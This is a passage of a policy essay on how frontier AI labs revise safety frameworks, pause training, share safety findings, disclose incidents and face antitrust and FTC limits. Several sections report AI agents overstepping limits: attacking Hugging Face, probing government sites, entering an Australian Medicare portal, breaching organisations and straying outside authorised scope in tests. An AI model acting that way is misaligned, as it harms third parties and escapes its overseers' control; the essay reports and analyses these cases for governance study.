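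### Clauses that depend on rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its safeguards conditional on what other developers do. According to Zhu, version 2 of its framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI included this change in the changelog, unlike the loss of outside access.

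The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not last. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified the company's models by the existing framework's thresholds.

Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework, which lets the company consider marginal risk when deciding whether to deploy a model. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already make possible. If one lab sells a model that can help design a weapon and has no safeguards, an equally unprotected model from a second lab adds little danger, and one from a third adds even less. Each lab can defend its own release, even though none has put safeguards in place.

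When the companies don't know what their rivals are doing, OpenAI's promise stays in force but Anthropic's doesn't take effect. OpenAI's safeguards apply until a competitor releases something dangerous, which is a public event. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has strong evidence about its competitors' models or safety measures, which it will often lack. If labs want conditional pledges to restrain one another, OpenAI's default is better, although a single careless release by a rival could weaken it.

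### Legal duties to explain a revision

Two sets of rules now govern how companies revise their frameworks. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

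Both sets of rules allow a company to weaken its promises, so neither is a ratchet. Neither requires a company to list individual changes, so a company could drop its promise of outside testing, write that it had "refined its evaluation process in line with current science", and reasonably claim to have explained the change. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it tightens or loosens the framework. A regulator could check this list against the old and new versions.

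Unannounced changes did not become rarer once the Californian duty applied. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before 2026 and 67% in the five since, while the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. But the later group includes companies with no earlier revision, and only two companies appear in both groups. Google DeepMind's strict rate fell from 75% to 48%, and Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%. This is far too little evidence to conclude that the law had no effect or made things worse.

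xAI's revision of June 2026 is perhaps more telling. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no published account of them, six months after the law took effect. This doesn't prove a breach, because the law leaves "material modification" undefined and applies it to the framework as a whole instead of to individual promises.

### Why the texts became looser

Competition is the most obvious explanation for the changes, and the companies themselves cite it for the most important ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three developers that revised their responses to a dangerous model to take account of rivals, are also among the closest competitors. But competition can't easily explain everything in the table, because some changes, such as renaming a committee, save a company little time. Of roughly 480 material changes, including additions, 86 concerned internal governance and only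 60 concerned what a company must do after a worrying test result.

Some early promises were also badly drafted. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then doubled the interval between assessments to six months because it thought rushed tests were worse than less frequent ones. The reason is sensible, but the new rule would also have permitted the three-day delay. If companies had only been correcting mistakes, one would expect more of the corrections to make promises stricter, unless nearly all the mistakes had been overly strict promises.

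Companies wrote the first frameworks quickly, for risks that did not yet exist, and knew they could revise them. If they had been unable to loosen their commitments later, they would probably have promised less, as the students did under a ratchet. Some of the disagreement about Anthropic concerns whether early supporters of if-then commitments ever expected a company to pause alone. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that it would be strange to read "if needed, we will delay" as containing an unwritten exception for cases where competitors carried on.

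New laws explain less of the loosening. If companies had been shifting their promises into documents written for regulators, many commitments would have moved, but Zhu found only eight that did. Without those eight, the share of weakenings is still about 75%. The share was also higher before 2026 (78%) than afterwards (72%), so most of the loosening came before the Californian law.

The documents written for regulators may also be weaker. Anthropic moved its plans for security audits into a separate compliance framework, and replaced detailed promises about independent experts with a statement that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objects that this framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

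Competition therefore seems to best explain why developers dropped the promises that would be hardest to keep, while poor drafting accounts for much of the rest. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a developer is more likely to see a promise to pause as a drafting error when a rival is catching up.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes remained careful in practice even as their written frameworks loosened. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It had already paused internal work on Astra, a new model that appeared to be approaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that this work was to resume only under stricter security. OpenAI also introduced monitoring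 with a compute overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI paused its Astra work on 7 August, about three and a half weeks before it confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's framework already called for a halt at that level, so the pause was mostly early compliance. The two-week break in training is harder to trace to any specific promise.

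In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

On 30 November, in a second essay about pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage describing this delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would halve the lead.

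*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use that model for research into more capable ones.

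Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead does not seem to have required it either, since he described the leading American companies as close together. But the policy may have led to some of the restraint. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its shares began trading.

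The delay is also difficult to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The best evidence for the delay is that Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt what it was already selling.

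These decisions weaken the view that companies will always do only the minimum their frameworks require. They don't replace a pledge, however, because a company that chooses to pause can also choose to end the pause, and its rivals have no promised end date or standard by which to judge it. A competitor that wanted to match Anthropic's six weeks would have to rely on Anthropic's own account of when they began.

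## Reporting between rival labs and the law that limits it

Rival AI developers already warn one another about dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. But almost none of this would show one lab whether another had skipped its promised tests or started a training run early. News of serious incidents caused by models in 2026 often took three months or more to become public. Closer reporting between the labs would help, but American competition law gives them reason to be wary of discussing their plans.

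### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel for reporting between labs is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association whose six members did best on the White House commitments. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, its founders planned to fund it, write its charter and lead it through an executive board. The companies that report to the Forum therefore also run it.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse a model, and new capabilities that could endanger the public. If lab A finds a trick that gets weapons advice out of its model, it can warn labs B and C, whose models may have the same weakness. Only other members receive the warning, which is sensible because publishing a working trick would help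 people use it. The Forum publishes more general lessons, such as the red-teaming update it released alongside *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

A warning like this does little harm to A and may spare B an embarrassing failure. Reporting that it had broken its own pledge would harm A much more, and the agreement, as the Forum has described it, doesn't cover such reports. Outsiders also can't see how many warnings the members send or how quickly they send them.

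### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that each would run its own tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour on the other's public models. Both relaxed some safeguards for these tests and published their findings on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found o3 at least as well behaved as its own Claude models in most respects, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated requests for help with drugs, weapons and attacks. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

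Both companies therefore published some results that favoured their rival. This is mildly encouraging, since competitors have reasons to exaggerate each other's faults. Each may have stayed fair because it knew the other was also writing a report.

But it would be hard to check a pledge this way. Both companies volunteered, and they tested only models that were already on sale. By the time they published their results, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-5, so neither report covered the other company's newest model. By questioning a finished model, a rival may discover that it gives dangerous advice, but not how much compute its developer spent on safety or whether the developer paused training when its framework required a pause.

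### How long the incidents of 2026 took to come out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had incidents in 2026 that they could have reported quickly. The table shows the number of days from the start of each incident until the public, or the government concerned, learned of it. It gives a range where only the month is known.

| Incident | Start | Who brought it to light | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
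| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, the victim | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, which told the government | 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April | Anthropic | 30 July | 91–120 days |
| A case at Google | May | The press, after which Google confirmed it | September | 93–152 days |

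Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the dates in OpenAI's August technical report and Fortune's coverage. Anthropic disclosed its breaches two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Anthropic may have reviewed its old tests because of OpenAI's trouble, in which case one disclosure prompted another, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

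None of the four cases became public through a report from a rival lab. All three developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and they may have warned one another in private. If they did, nobody passed the warning to the Australian government, which had to wait for OpenAI to inform it.

These delays combine the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it then took to tell anyone. They are probably shorter than the average for all incidents, because undiscovered incidents can't appear in the table. These were also accidents, which the companies had good reason to find and stop, whereas a lab secretly breaking a pledge would try to hide it.

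Even so, an 84-day delay is long for this industry. In the repeated game between labs A and B, it would let one lab cheat for about a quarter before the other could respond. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). By the time a rival learned of a breach, the model in question might already have a successor.

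### Deadlines for telling the government

The Medicare case pushed Australia towards a legal duty to report. The law firm Piper Alderman, in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), notes that the government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. The government plans to make frontier developers notify it of incidents "rapidly" and to create a regulator that can penalise those that don't. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects the legislation in early 2027.

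California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days of discovering them, but the law doesn't address a company that takes three months to notice an incident. It also covers a narrow set of events, which may not include an agent entering a statistics portal without causing serious harm. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British rules.

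A company that reports an incident also gives evidence to anyone who wants to punish it. Piper Alderman observe that the Australian announcement does not mention limits on how officials may use what a company tells them, although the official review recommended exploring protections for those who report. Airlines and hospitals face the same problem, and their regulators often promise leniency for prompt reports. Without such a promise, a lab's lawyers may advise it to investigate for as long as the law allows before reporting.

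### A standards body run by the labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an organisation that could set common rules for such reports. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

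Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from the journalist 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which retells a September story in the US technology publication The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

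The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the labs' existing voluntary promises into specific practices
- deciding who is qualified to audit a lab

The third job could make pledges much easier to compare. If the Authority defined "safety testing", lab B could no longer raise its share of compute by relabelling ordinary quality checks. The fourth would fill a gap in the White House Accord, which doesn't say who counts as an independent auditor. But signatories are due to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, so they may sign contracts before the Authority writes its standard.

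Reports conflict on whether the Authority has launched. The detailed accounts, all from late September, describe a plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the target as the end of 2026 or early 2027. When these accounts appeared, the working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, some of whom nobody had contacted, and had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or leave that to the US government's testing centre. The Authority seems to exist as a project but has no public record of setting a standard or checking a lab.

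### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private organisation, but American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can discipline FINRA for failing to enforce its rules.

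| | FINRA | The planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
| Public regulator above it | The SEC | None; the labs dropped federal oversight from the plan |

The other powers are effective because membership is compulsory. A broker that FINRA expels has to stop dealing with the public. If the Authority expelled lab C for skipping its tests, C could still release its next model and would lose only the right to call itself a member.

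The SEC also protects the public from a regulator that is too friendly with its members, and protects members from unfair treatment. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The labs would probably struggle to give their Authority comparable power without a similar agency above it.

The Authority could also gain some leverage if insurers charged uncertified labs more or government departments bought only from certified ones, because expulsion would then cost a company money. The nuclear operators' institute benefited from an insurer's support, but it could also call on a regulator that could close plants.

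The plan's reach is uncertain too. According to 李, the working group does not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though their models could qualify later if they became capable enough. Meta, one of the largest American developers, would then be free to benefit from the others' restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had argued in July that early design choices would determine whether a FINRA-style body worked, and the choice to go ahead without the government is probably the most consequential so far.

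### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts usually judge such agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But courts condemn some agreements "per se", without hearing any justification, including bare agreements between competitors to restrict output.

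Suppose labs A, B and C each plan to release a better model in March but agree to wait until July. Their customers get the better models four months late, and no lab risks losing business to the other two in the meantime. A court could treat this like an agreement among three oil companies to pump less. The labs would argue that they needed the time for safety tests, but that argument would be unlikely to help them if the court treated the pact as a bare restriction of output.

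The Supreme Court has rejected a similar safety argument. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. In 1978 the court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

Sharing safety findings is different because each lab remains free to decide what to sell and when. If lab A tells lab B about a jailbreak, B can fix its model and still release it on schedule. Holland & Knight makes a similar distinction, saying that a court would view a joint promise to slow down very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

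This creates a problem for any pledge about speed. To know whether A is keeping its pledge, B needs to know A's training schedule and release plans, and that information would also let the two stop competing. An outside evaluator could review every lab's schedule and tell the others only whether that lab had kept its pledge. This would protect the labs' secrets, but if the pledge itself were illegal, the evaluator would be helping to enforce it.

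The law offers companies limited protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, they can register certain joint ventures. Courts then judge those ventures under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs recover their actual losses instead of three times that amount. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial for a pacing agreement. The antitrust agencies also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They began consulting on replacements in February 2026 but had issued none when the newsletter AI Central published *The “Safety” Cartel*.

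### A lawsuit and a waiver

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies reduced the value of the subscriptions by agreeing to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

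The plaintiffs' evidence includes the public replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave on the day the essay came out. But executives can praise a rival's proposal without agreeing to carry it out. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That statement asked the government to support a global slowdown, and asking a government to act is usually lawful. The case looks weak on the facts reported so far, though it could still make the labs' lawyers more cautious about what executives say to each other.

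Amodei had foreseen the problem in his essay, writing that the government need not take part in talks between the labs but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law. His colleague Chris Lehane told reporters that the three companies could work together on safety without the waiver, according to Business Today.

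The two companies may both be right, because they were discussing somewhat different proposals. OpenAI wanted to begin with standards and outside evaluators, which probably need no waiver. Amodei also wanted the labs to consider common limits on compute and on the use of AI to improve AI, and a court could treat those limits as restrictions on output.

Antitrust specialists seem closer to OpenAI's position. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of them, and most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The labs could describe a specific arrangement, such as a shared rule against releasing any model before an outside test, and learn whether the department would challenge it before they signed. But such a letter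 does not bind private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could still sue.

Congress could settle more of the question. AI Central describes proposals for a legal safe harbour, including one from the International Center for Law & Economics that would set a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations. The leading labs together would very likely exceed it. A law that imposed the same safety rules on every company would avoid much of the problem, since the companies would not have to make an agreement with each other. Bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but Tam, in *United States*, notes that none has passed. Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure that every company complies, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

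### Cartel or safety measure

Critics suspect that the labs want more than safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". AI Central argues that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model gains influence over when a competitor's model may go on sale. It adds in *Incumbent Advantage* that the leading labs already have the safety teams and board committees that such standards require, while smaller developers would have to pay to build them. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has described the labs' safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out.

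These worries have a basis in history. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. The three labs are also planning their Authority before anyone has decided who else may join.

But a cartel usually profits by selling less at a higher price. A threshold that covered only the most capable models would first affect the companies that proposed it, and would affect developers with weaker models later or not at all. The critics' suspicion would be more convincing if the Authority set the same expensive requirements for a small developer's less capable model. An open membership rule and published standards would let outsiders check whether it did.

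Smaller rivals can free ride if the Authority leaves them out, but covering them may burden them unfairly. The labs also face conflicting lawsuits. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. These groups say the companies are illegally pressing ahead, while plaintiffs in other litigation say that all of them except Meta illegally agreed to slow down.

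### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices, so the FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise, even a voluntary one. The agency has to show that the company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their choices, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

The FTC has a strong case against lab A if the lab advertises that an independent auditor checks every new model, a hospital buys the model partly for that reason, and no such auditor exists. The FTC might struggle if the lab broke an equally precise promise about how it guards its model weights, because few people consider that when they choose a chatbot.

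The Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes this route because it gives the White House Accord some force without a new regulator. The agency is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, including how they contained and disclosed the year's incidents. It disclosed the investigation on 30 September, and AI Central reports that it plans to compel executives to testify.

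However, the remedy is slow and often mild. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and it can seek fines if the company later violates the order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company accepted an order that became final in 2012. The FTC later accused Facebook of violating that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also left the FTC with fewer ways to recover money for customers.

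A rival lab can complain to the FTC but can't force it to act. It can also sue under federal false-advertising law if it can show that it lost business because of the false claim. Ferguson's view of the safety campaign may affect which promises his agency enforces. He could pursue a company for hiding an incident but not want to enforce its pledge to slow down.

California goes further by allowing fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. That makes part of a voluntary pledge legally enforceable, though the maximum fine is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November. Neither California's law nor the FTC's power stops a company from weakening its promise, so a lab whose framework forbids releasing a model can change the framework and then release the model without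 deceiving anyone.
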